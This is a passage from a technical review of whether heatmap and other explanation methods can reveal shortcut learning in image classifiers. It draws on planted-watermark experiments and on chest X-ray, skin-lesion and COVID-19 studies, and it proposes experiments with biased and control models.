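| Biased | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The biased networks relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the class. The balanced networks scored about the same on all three test sets, which makes them suitable controls.

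The researchers then made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and produced heatmaps of both for every network. They divided the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average importance of a pixel anywhere in the image:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p \in W} |a_p|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{p} |a_p|}$$

Here $a_p$ is the importance of pixel $p$, $W$ is the set of 1,983 watermark pixels and $D$ is the total of 16,384 pixels. A score of 2 means watermark pixels are twice as important as the average pixel.

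They tested integrated gradients, two versions of relevance propagation, Gradient SHAP (which approximates SHAP with gradients) and deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation. For comparison, they applied a simple edge filter to the photographs. It adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself, so the result is zero in a uniform area and large at a sharp edge. The filter doesn't use the network at all. The mean scores for cat photographs with the watermark were:

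| Method | Biased networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Relevance propagation, positive and negative parts separate | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

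Without the watermark, the same area of the same photographs scored between 0.99 and 1.24 on the networks' heatmaps. Across all three kinds of network, the watermark's presence in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the score, depending on the method. Whether a network was trained on the biased or the balanced set explained only 2% or 3%. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied between photographs.

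The 3% figure excludes the networks trained without watermarks. When the analysis included them, the training set explained 8% to 31% of the variance. This doesn't show that the heatmaps detected the shortcut, because the highest scores came from networks that could not have learned it.

The 3% also understates the difference between the biased and balanced networks. The analysis pooled photographs with and without the watermark, so the watermark itself accounts for most of the variance. The published means and standard errors imply that for watermarked cat photographs alone, the training set explains roughly 11% of the variance for integrated gradients and 19% for the second version of relevance propagation. These heatmaps therefore contain some information about the shortcut, but an auditor needs a control model to use it. An integrated gradients score of 1.9 is hard to interpret alone,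 because the average is 1.7 for balanced networks and 2.4 for networks trained without watermarks.

### Why a heatmap might highlight the watermark

Clark and colleagues considered several possible reasons for a high score. People usually assume that it means the watermark carries information about the class. If so, the biased networks should have had much higher scores than the others. Their scores should also have been high when the watermark was missing from its usual position, because its absence suggests a cat, but those scores were close to 1.

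Another possibility is suppression, in which a network uses a feature that says nothing about the class to clean up one that does. Suppose a pixel on the animal has brightness $A = z + w$, where $z$ is useful information about the fur and $w$ is the brightness added by the watermark. A background pixel has brightness $B = w$. In balanced data, $B$ does not predict the class, but the network can subtract it to recover the useful part:

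$$f = A - B = (z + w) - w = z$$

A small change in $B$ alone affects the output as much as an equal change in $A$, so a gradient heatmap gives both pixels the same importance. But erasing the whole watermark lowers $A$ and $B$ together and leaves the output unchanged. The heatmap therefore describes the calculation accurately, even though the model does not rely on the watermark as a shortcut. On an X-ray, a network might similarly use the visible part of a drain to correct for the drain's shadow over the lung, and stopping it from doing so could make its predictions worse.

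If the scores reflected learned suppression of the watermark, they would be high in the balanced networks and low in networks trained without watermarks, which had no chance to learn suppression. Instead, the networks trained without watermarks had the highest scores. Novelty could explain that result, but not why the watermark also scored well above average in networks whose training data often included it.

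Clark and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the watermark's salience, meaning its brightness and sharp edges. The edge filter's score was close to those of several explanation methods, which supports this conclusion. The researchers accept that information and novelty may also contribute.

Another experiment tested whether brightness or edges mattered more. The researchers reversed the colour coding, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks were about as accurate as the old ones. But with Gradient SHAP and the basic rule of relevance propagation, adding the watermark now lowered its score instead of raising it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the biased and balanced networks.

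The formula for integrated gradients suggests why:

$$a_p = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_p}\,dt$$

Here $x'$ is the starting image, which is 0 everywhere by default. The method therefore multiplies the average gradient at each pixel by that pixel's value, so a pixel coded as 0 gets no importance however much the network uses it. The basic rule of relevance propagation also multiplies by pixel values. This multiplication cannot be the full explanation, because the other version of relevance propagation does it too and still highlighted the watermark after the reversal. It is a concern for X-rays, though, because drains, pacemakers and printed letters are usually bright, and the default settings could favour the artefacts that auditors look for.

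Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern for lightness, a feature with no specific location in a picture. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The biased networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, so they relied heavily on lightness. Most methods still gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whatever the training set. The exception was deconvolution, which gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the biased networks, as a useful method should.

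### How far the result reaches

The experiment used photographs and a single network design with only three convolutional layers, whereas chest X-ray models are usually much deeper. The watermark covered 12% of the picture, far more than a drain or a small hospital tag would. The shortcut was also fairly weak, as it gave the right answer for only 80% of the training images. A stronger one might have produced a larger difference between biased and balanced networks.

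Using absolute values may have hidden part of that difference. The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in a biased network, while in a balanced network some of its pixels might count for "dog" and others for "cat". Taking absolute values makes these two patterns look alike. Clark and colleagues also kept each method's default settings, as many users do, so it is unclear whether a better starting image would improve integrated gradients. Someone looking for an unknown artefact would have trouble choosing that image.

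The high scores of the networks trained without watermarks may not be false alarms. Their AUROC was 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.85 on the biased test set, where most of the watermarks were on dogs. This suggests that the unfamiliar watermark pushed their predictions towards "cat". If so, highlighting it was partly correct, even though the networks had not learned a shortcut. A spurious score, which counts how many predictions change when the artefact appears, would have shown whether the watermark had this effect. The comparison between biased and balanced networks is safer because the balanced networks' AUROC hardly depended on the watermark.

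There is also evidence that training can change a heatmap even when visual salience stays the same. When Hägele and colleagues biased tumour labels towards the centre of each patch, the heatmaps shifted there too, although the centre was no brighter or sharper than before.

Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, the heatmap method that chest X-ray studies use most, but it did well in an earlier experiment by Yang and Kim (2019), reported in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into pictures of scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy to chance but did not harm the second's, so a good method should give the objects much more importance in the first network. TCAV and Grad-CAM showed the largest differences in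 importance between the two networks.

Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers, pasting a dog into every picture from one class for the first classifier, two classes for the second and so on up to all ten. The more classes had a dog, the less it helped to identify the scene. Removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forest pictures from 97% to 78% when only that class had one, but when every class had one, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM and TCAV followed this decline in importance closely, but guided backpropagation kept showing the dog's outline.

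In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a picture left the network's output almost unchanged. Most methods still gave the area much more importance in over 80% of the pictures, but Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did not. The salience problem therefore seems to affect some methods much more than others, though a pasted dog is easier to locate on Grad-CAM's coarse grid than a thin drain.

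### Earlier evidence from photographs and X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) showed in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* that a successful result can be hard to interpret without a control model. They trained a network on images of birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of backgrounds correctly with no animal present, which confirms that it had learned the shortcut. They then compared heatmaps from 15 methods with two ideal maps and concluded that the methods could identify this fault.

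The first ideal map gave equal importance to the whole background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods had similarities of 0.44 to 0.70 with it, and the other two scored below 0.1. The second ideal map weighted the background by each method's own heatmap of the same scene without the animal, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. VarGrad scored 0.08 with the first map and 0.98 with the second. Neither comparison included heatmaps from a network trained without the shortcut, so the scores don't show whether such a network would have produced similar heatmaps.

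In another test in the 2020 study, researchers replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random values, and the maps from guided backpropagation, deconvolution and some versions of relevance propagation hardly changed. If a biased and a control model differ mainly in those layers, these methods cannot be used to distinguish them, which is a reason to doubt that a highlighted artefact shows that the model relies on it.

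The study's 54 participants were still somewhat suspicious of the biased model. With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 out of 5 for a normal model and 2 for the biased one. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most participants said the biased model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested whether models with better heatmaps perform better on new patients. They combined chest X-rays from two collections and selected patients so that 90% of those with an enlarged heart came from one collection. They reversed this pattern in the test set. They also trained a control model on data in which each class came equally from both collections.

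The control model had an AUROC of 0.93 on its own test set, and the biased model had 0.70 on the reversed test set. The biased model's average heatmap showed more importance at the shoulders than the control model's, and its integrated gradients maps overlapped less with the central part of the X-ray (0.33 compared with 0.42). Supporters of heatmaps would expect these differences. But each model's maps came from its own test images, so some of the difference may come from the patients.

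Viviano and colleagues then tried to correct biased models with several training methods that use an outline of the relevant area. For pneumonia, with the X-ray view as the shortcut, the uncorrected model had an AUROC of 0.20. One correction raised it to 0.68, while the overlap of the integrated gradients maps with the radiologists' boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Another produced the best overlap but raised the AUROC only to 0.49, no better than chance. A heatmap that moves towards the disease is therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked. These results are less informative about detecting shortcuts, because a model can stop using the view and still use areas outside the boxes.

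Their clearest false alarm came from artificial pictures. The task was to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two, and in the unaltered training pictures a small box in a bottom corner indicated the answer. One network was trained only on pictures in which the pixels around the crosses had been shuffled, which destroyed the box. It could not have learned the shortcut, and it did well on test pictures in which the box indicated the wrong answer. Its average heatmap still highlighted the box. A likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so filters that detect the edges of a cross also respond to the edges of a box.

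Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a related effect in a vision transformer trained on everyday photographs, not X-rays. The network has 144 attention heads, units that select which parts of the image to combine. On 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one of these heads concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals often print text. Filling in the corner with realistic texture raised the head's attention to the lungs by 52% on those X-rays and hardly changed it on the others.

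The head therefore responded to the corner before the network could have learned any link between the text and a disease. Muhumuza and Kalenzi next disabled the head in a classifier trained on chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the X-rays on which the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the rest. Disabling two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that removing a few heads makes no difference because other heads also carry the information about the text. Their results fit equally well with a classifier that doesn't use the text. Filling in the corner showed what the head responds to, but testing whether the classifier relies on the text requires checking whether its diagnosis changes when the text is removed. Without that test, an attention map that highlights printed text should not count as proof of a shortcut.

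### Comparing biased and control models on the same X-rays

An experiment with chest drains could settle the question for medical images. The researchers would remove cases where the drain and the diagnosis disagree from one training set, balance another set of the same size, and train perhaps ten models on each to allow for random variation. They would then test the models on such conflicting cases and on images with the drains erased, to confirm that only the biased models rely on drains.

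The researchers would then apply the explanation method to every model, using the same held-out X-rays, on which a radiologist had outlined the drains. They would measure the importance assigned to the drain area, keeping positive and negative values separate, and apply an edge filter for comparison. Suppose the drain area scored 2.0 on average in the biased models and 1.9 in the controls, with individual controls ranging from 1.6 to 2.2. A highlighted drain would then be almost no evidence that a single model relies on it. If the controls instead ranged from 0.9 to 1.1, a score of 2.0 would be strong evidence of reliance. The researchers would also train further models with some of the conflicting cases restored, to test whether the score falls as reliance falls.

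Several published designs come close. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* probably comes closest in how it creates the shortcut, since it selects real patients and explains the biased and control models on the same X-rays. But its shortcut is the patient's sex, which has no outline to check a heatmap against. The necrosis experiment by Hägele and colleagues had such outlines, but only five images, and leaving necrosis out of the training data did not make it a predictor of either class.

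The 2022 experiment on hand X-rays by Adebayo and colleagues has the best checks of whether the model relies on the artefact, and the artefact's position is known. However, the artefact was pasted in, and the false-alarm figures are hard to interpret. In the chest X-ray experiment by Sun and colleagues, guided backpropagation scored about the same with and without a shortcut, but there were no control models that ignored the artefact in the images scored. Adapting any of these designs to drains would mainly require outlines of the drains on the test images and enough conflicting cases to train the control models.

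## Do results on planted shortcuts carry over to shortcuts found in practice?

If an explanation method passed the chest drain experiment by highlighting drains in the biased models and not in the controls, a hospital would still need to know whether it works on models that nobody biased on purpose. The shortcuts in those models come from how hospitals treat patients and collect images, and they differ from planted ones in ways that may make them harder to detect.

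### How natural shortcuts differ from planted ones

Many planted shortcuts predict the label perfectly, but hospital data rarely contain such strong correlations. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) report drain rates for a hand-labelled part of CheXpert. About 50% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women without a pneumothorax. In a set with equal numbers of men and women, half of each with a pneumothorax, the rule "drain means pneumothorax" would be right for about 66% of images. Removing every image that contradicts the rule would raise this to 100%.

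Even the strength of a natural shortcut can be uncertain. In ChestX-ray14, fewer than half of the pneumothorax cases had a drain according to the labels that Olesen and colleagues used, but Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set.

A model is likely to rely more on signs of the disease when the shortcut is less strongly correlated with the label, so the shortcut would stand out less in a correct explanation.

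Planted shortcuts also tend to be easy for a network to learn. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pairs of pictures, one above the other, each of which perfectly predicted the label. They then blanked out the top picture in the test images. When the top picture was a handwritten digit and the bottom one a coat or dress, accuracy fell to 51%, so the network had learned only the digit. When the top picture was an aeroplane or a car instead, accuracy stayed at 99%, because the clothes were easier to recognise than the vehicles. A bright tag or a coloured square is among the easiest features to learn, while a natural shortcut may be only slightly easier to learn than the disease.

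Experimenters usually plant one shortcut at a time and know where it is. Hospital images can contain several, including scanner differences that have no specific location. Some experiments come closer to these conditions. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* varied the position of the planted squares and combined several shortcuts in one dataset. Won and colleagues used properties of real breast scans as shortcuts, including image orientation and field strength.

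### Detectives trained on planted shortcuts

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether results on planted shortcuts carry over to natural ones. It examines the sharpness and contrast of chest X-rays, which depend on the machine, its settings and the software that processes the image. Cropping cannot remove these differences because they affect the lungs too.

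A "certified shortcut detective" is an ordinary classifier that has learned to recognise one planted shortcut. Zhang and colleagues took 46,894 X-rays without findings from one US hospital, split them randomly into two equal classes, and altered the sharpness of every image in one class. Since no image showed disease, sharpness was the only systematic difference for a network to learn. The researchers trained other detectives on contrast in the same way, and repeated the process with five network designs.

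The researchers then ran two tests of each detector on 25,317 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group. The patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and months, so the researchers expected no difference in sharpness or contrast between their X-rays. In the first test, they used the detector's output to predict COVID-19, and it had to score close to 0.5. In the second, they planted the shortcut in one of the two classes, and the detector had to separate the classes almost perfectly.

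All the detectives passed, and Zhang and colleagues applied them to other collections. These are the AUROCs for one network design, DenseNet:

| X-rays | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Ford, unaltered | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Henry Ford, shortcut planted in COVID-19 cases | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COVIDx (public collection) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
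| BIMCV (11 hospitals in Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Real X-rays against synthetic ones | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The detectives clearly flagged COVIDx. The researchers then trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images. The COVIDx classifier had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the Wisconsin, BIMCV and MIDRC images. The Henry Ford classifier scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the others. The COVIDx classifier's failure on images from other collections is good independent support for the detectives' finding.

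The result does not show how much of the failure came from sharpness and contrast. The perfect internal score is higher than either detective achieved, so COVIDx probably contains other shortcuts. Adjusting the sharpness of test images and checking whether the COVIDx classifier's predictions changed would have directly tested its reliance on sharpness.

The tests also covered only the two extremes, no shortcut and a shortcut in every image of a class. A score of 0.84 lies between them and could arise in more than one way. The AUROC would be 0.84 if 68% of the COVID-19 images were unmistakably different in sharpness and the other 32% were no different, but a modest difference in every image could produce the same score. Testing the detectors on planted shortcuts of several strengths would make such scores easier to interpret.

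The cut-off is also applied loosely. Zhang and colleagues write that an AUROC significantly different from 0.5 indicates a shortcut, but they count MIDRC as free of shortcuts even though its confidence interval for sharpness, 0.45 to 0.46, excludes 0.5.

In the last row of the table, the contrast detective separated real X-rays almost perfectly from realistic-looking ones made by the image generator RoentGen. Its AUROC of 0.05 is as informative as one of 0.95, because the scores only run in the opposite direction. This supports the worry that a classifier shown a counterfactual image may react to traces of the edit instead of the feature the auditor meant to change.

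The detectives examine a collection of images rather than a finished model. Their results show that knowledge gained from planted shortcuts can transfer to real data, but not that a heatmap method that does well on planted shortcuts would also do well on real ones. The detectives also test only for the property they were trained on, so somebody has to suspect that property first.

### How researchers found shortcuts in existing data

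Researchers found the best-known natural shortcut, chest drains, without using explanation methods. A radiologist noticed the drains while reviewing a model's errors in another image collection, which led Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues to look for them in CheXpert. They labelled images by hand and compared test scores for patients with and without drains. Enlarging the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images narrowed the gap in scores only from 0.10 to 0.08. On ChestX-ray14, the networks trained on 24,000 images scored 0.81 for patients with drains and 0.66 for those without.

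They also drew a map that places images close together if the network's internal activations for them are similar. Images with and without a pneumothorax formed distinct areas, but pneumothorax images with drains largely overlapped with those without drains, so someone looking at the map would have had little reason to suspect that the network was relying on drains.

Olesen and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the same two collections without specifying one in advance. Their method, slice discovery, groups images by the network's activations and ranks the groups by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. A person then compares the best and worst groups. For pneumothorax, these groups differed in how many images showed drains, so the method recovered the known shortcut.

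For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, the researchers noticed heart monitor cables, which nobody had been looking for. They labelled 100 images from each group. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the worst group and 10% of the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% of the worst group and 99% of the best. One would expect this pattern if the network treated cables as a sign of atelectasis.

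The cables are still only a hypothesized cause, because Olesen and colleagues did not erase them from the images or test the network on balanced groups. Patients on a monitor may also differ in other ways. Achara and colleagues point out that finding a group with many errors does not show whether one cue, several cues or a lack of visible disease caused them. The evidence for drains is stronger. The network's AUROC differed between men and women in CheXpert, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers balanced the data so that the same share of each sex had drains.

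#### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

In a widely used collection of skin images, 46% of the benign lesions have a coloured calibration patch beside them and none of the malignant ones do. Earlier researchers had reported this bias. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, measured how much it affected a classifier. They inserted patches into 361 images of malignant lesions, and used a network that fills in missing parts of a picture to replace existing patches with skin. They then retrained the classifier on images with the patches replaced, which provided a comparison model:

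| Test | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before and after adding a patch to malignant images | 0.886 → 0.191 | 0.839 → 0.512 |
| Malignant images whose diagnosis changed | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| Specificity before and after removing the patch from benign images | 0.999 → 0.788 | 0.999 → 0.993 |
| Benign images whose diagnosis changed | 21.1% | 0.6% |

Placing a patch next to a cancer led the original classifier to miss most cancers. But adding patches also changed a third of the diagnoses made by the retrained classifier, which had never been shown a patch and so could not have learned to link one with benign lesions. Filling the same area with artificial skin had little effect, so the changes were not just due to the patches covering something important. The patches may have disturbed the retrained classifier because they were unfamiliar. The removal test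 avoids this problem because both classifiers had been shown many images without patches, and it separates the two classifiers much more clearly.

Nauta and colleagues also suggest that patches in the skin images tend to appear with lesions that are easier to recognise as benign, a correlation that random planting would not reproduce. The original classifier's specificity was 0.788 on benign images after the researchers removed the patches, but 0.537 on benign images that never had one. If the suggestion is right, simply comparing images with and without patches would exaggerate the classifier's reliance on them.

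The researchers used no heatmap in this case, and their editing measured a shortcut that was already known. When they replaced random areas with skin to check the filling method, the predicted probability of cancer sometimes fell unexpectedly because they had covered ruler markings. Rulers appear more often beside malignant lesions, so the classifier may have learned a second shortcut.

#### Several shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

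Heatmaps contributed more in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Following earlier papers, DeGrave and colleagues combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites with negative X-rays from a single US hospital. The first sign of trouble came from an ordinary test on X-rays from another source, where the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

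DeGrave and colleagues then used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many starting images instead of one. The heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the shoulders. An image generator trained to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, and vice versa, often changed the markers and the image borders. The generator had learned how the two collections differed, not which features the classifiers used, but its edits usually changed the classifiers' predictions.

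The researchers confirmed two of these suspected shortcuts by editing X-rays. In their published example, swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a greater effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another X-ray, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

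Here the explanations helped identify several specific shortcuts in one model, and the edits showed that two of them affected predictions. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that heatmaps can help discover shortcuts. But the researchers already knew that the two classes came from different places and that an earlier pneumonia model had relied on text in X-rays. They also could not count the shortcuts that the heatmaps missed. Differences in sharpness or contrast, for example, would not have appeared as a highlighted object.

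Without the follow-up edits, such heatmaps only suggest that a model relies on the features they highlight. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports gradient maps that highlight monitor wires, tubes and annotations, and says only that they "possibly" show a shortcut.

An external test can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view in images from new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a model that relies on it will score just as well on the external test.

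#### Classifying images with the disease region hidden

*Mask of Truth* looked for shortcuts using knowledge of where a disease should appear, rather than starting from a suspected artefact. It used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. A network trained on full images detected pleural effusion with an AUROC of 0.86 when the lungs were blacked out, but 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. Other networks, trained and tested on images with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, still reached AUROCs of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident recognised only 2 of the 35 conditions present in images with the lungs hidden.

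The gap between 0.86 and 0.47 probably overstates the reliance on shortcuts. The network's training images had no blacked-out areas, and a close outline of the lungs may exclude some of the fluid. When the whole rectangle around the lungs was visible, the AUROC rose to 0.91, so the network may have used something near the edges of the lungs. The networks trained without the rectangle avoid both problems, but their results show only that the rest of the image contains useful information, which a network trained on full images may not use.

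Masking therefore gave the first sign of a possible shortcut, and SHAP maps were used to investigate it. For an enlarged heart, the maps highlighted pacemakers, which a doctor can recognise as a likely shortcut. In images with the lungs hidden, the maps highlighted areas near the edges for no apparent reason.

On photographs of the eye, SHAP highlighted the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma. The useful sign is how much of the disc the hollow in it takes up, but the network may have used only the disc's size. When the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in glaucoma images only, the AUROC of a network trained on that area rose to 1.0. A heatmap can highlight the region doctors examine even when the network relies on a different feature of that region than they do.

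### What passing and failing a planted test are worth

An artefact that determines the label by itself should be easy for an explanation method to detect. If a method misses it, there is little reason to expect that method to detect a fainter natural shortcut. Detecting the artefact shows only that the method works for that kind of feature at that strength.

Suppose half of all explanation methods can detect natural shortcuts, and that 95% of these methods and 60% of the others pass an easy test on a planted shortcut. A pass then raises the probability that a method can detect natural shortcuts from 50% to only 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. These figures are invented, but a failure will be stronger evidence than a pass whenever a test is easy enough for many poor methods to pass.

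The argument assumes that shortcuts become easier to detect as they get stronger, which is not true for every method. Slice discovery looks for groups of images that the model gets wrong. If an experimenter removes all the conflicting cases from both the training and the test data, a biased model will make hardly any errors, and the method will have nothing to find. In hospital data the correlation is only partial, so some conflicting cases remain and can form such a group. A search for unusual heatmaps can also fail when nearly every image in a class has the artefact, because heatmaps that highlight it are then no longer unusual. If these methods miss a planted shortcut at full strength, that is only weak evidence that they would miss a natural one.

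Explanation methods can also miss a feature that a network learns easily. The networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained learned to use a blurred background, yet none of the four heatmap methods identified it. This is a good reason to doubt that those methods would reveal the sharpness difference in COVIDx, but it has little relevance to chest drains, which have a definite position. A failure is therefore strong evidence only against using the method for similar features, and only if the experimenter has confirmed that the model relies on the planted feature.

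Murali and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how well success on planted shortcuts carries over. They applied one warning sign, prediction depth, to shortcuts of increasing realism. Prediction depth is the number of layers a network needs before its classification of an image settles. A planted white patch reduced the average depth for images of Japanese characters from 5.25 layers to 1.06. For COVID-19 and pneumonia datasets that combined different sources, the classifications of many images also settled within the first four layers.

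The pattern was weaker in real pneumothorax data, with suspicious peaks at layers 4 and 40 but also a large one at layer 88. Grad-CAM maps of the early layers highlighted drains and other artefacts, and the network's AUROC was 0.94 with drains and 0.74 without. The sign seen with planted shortcuts did appear in the real data, but the researchers knew about the drains, and an auditor who did not might have dismissed the smaller peaks.

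Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, went further by testing a method at many strengths before using it on natural data. For each layer of a network, ICON divides the variation in activations among a list of named concepts, the outcome itself and an unexplained remainder:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \mathrm{Imp}(y) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

Here $\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share that belongs to concept $c_k$, $\mathrm{Imp}(y)$ is the share of the outcome and $\sigma^2$ is the remainder. If two concepts overlap, the one that contributes more receives the shared part. This is meant to prevent false alarms about concepts that merely correlate with something the model uses.

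The researchers added an imitation microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of melanoma images and trained a classifier at each of ten levels. As the percentage of images with the lens increased, the lens's share of the importance assigned to the listed concepts and diagnoses in the final output rose from about 0% to 43%. They also audited the classifier trained without the lens, using images in which the lens and melanoma were correlated. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% in the last two layers. A linear probe, which tests only whether activations contain information about a concept, assigned it up to 12%.

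They then audited a network that used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy. ICON identified sex as the main influence. Sex and binge drinking correlated at only 0.23, far weaker than most planted shortcuts. If the sample had equal numbers of men and women, and of binge drinkers and others, guessing from sex alone would be right 61.5% of the time, so sex could account for all of the network's accuracy. After retraining on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The balanced sample was smaller, which may explain part of the fall, but the result supports the audit's finding.

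This is encouraging evidence that a method tested at graded strengths can work on a weak natural shortcut. However, the researchers had included sex in the list of 30 concepts they supplied. A large unexplained remainder can be a sign that such a list is missing a concept, but an auditor can't tell from the remainder which concept it is.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A convincing experiment would weaken a planted shortcut in steps, from perfect correlation with the disease to the correlation found in hospitals. If the shortcut were chest drains, every pneumothorax case in the first training set would have a drain, and no other case would. In the last set, about 50% of pneumothorax cases and 19% of the rest would have one, as in the labelled part of CheXpert. The experiment would also need control models and training sets of the same size and disease prevalence.

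Earlier experiments have used parts of this design. Xing and colleagues used ten levels of bias for the X-ray view, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) increased the share of dog photographs with a planted patch while measuring how well its maps located the patch. Neither experiment tested whether people could find an unknown shortcut.

The experiment should include several kinds of shortcut, such as chest drains, the X-ray view and image sharpness, with some models relying on two at once. The auditors would receive the models in random order, without knowing which shortcuts the experimenters had planted or which models were controls. They would name every feature they believed each model relied on. Other researchers would separately measure each model's actual reliance, using edited images and cases where the shortcut and the diagnosis conflict. The experiment would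 then give a detection rate and a false alarm rate for each explanation method at each shortcut strength.

The same auditors would then examine models trained on unaltered hospital data. If the methods that did best on the weaker planted shortcuts also did best on these models, developers could use planted tests to choose a method. If the methods ranked differently, even a good score on a weak planted shortcut would be a poor guide to how well a method detects shortcuts in practice.

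Scoring this last stage would be harder, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in an ordinary hospital model. The researchers could count misses only among the shortcuts they already knew. If an auditor named a new one, such as the monitor cables, the researchers would have to edit the images or retrain the model on balanced data to find out whether the model had really relied on it.
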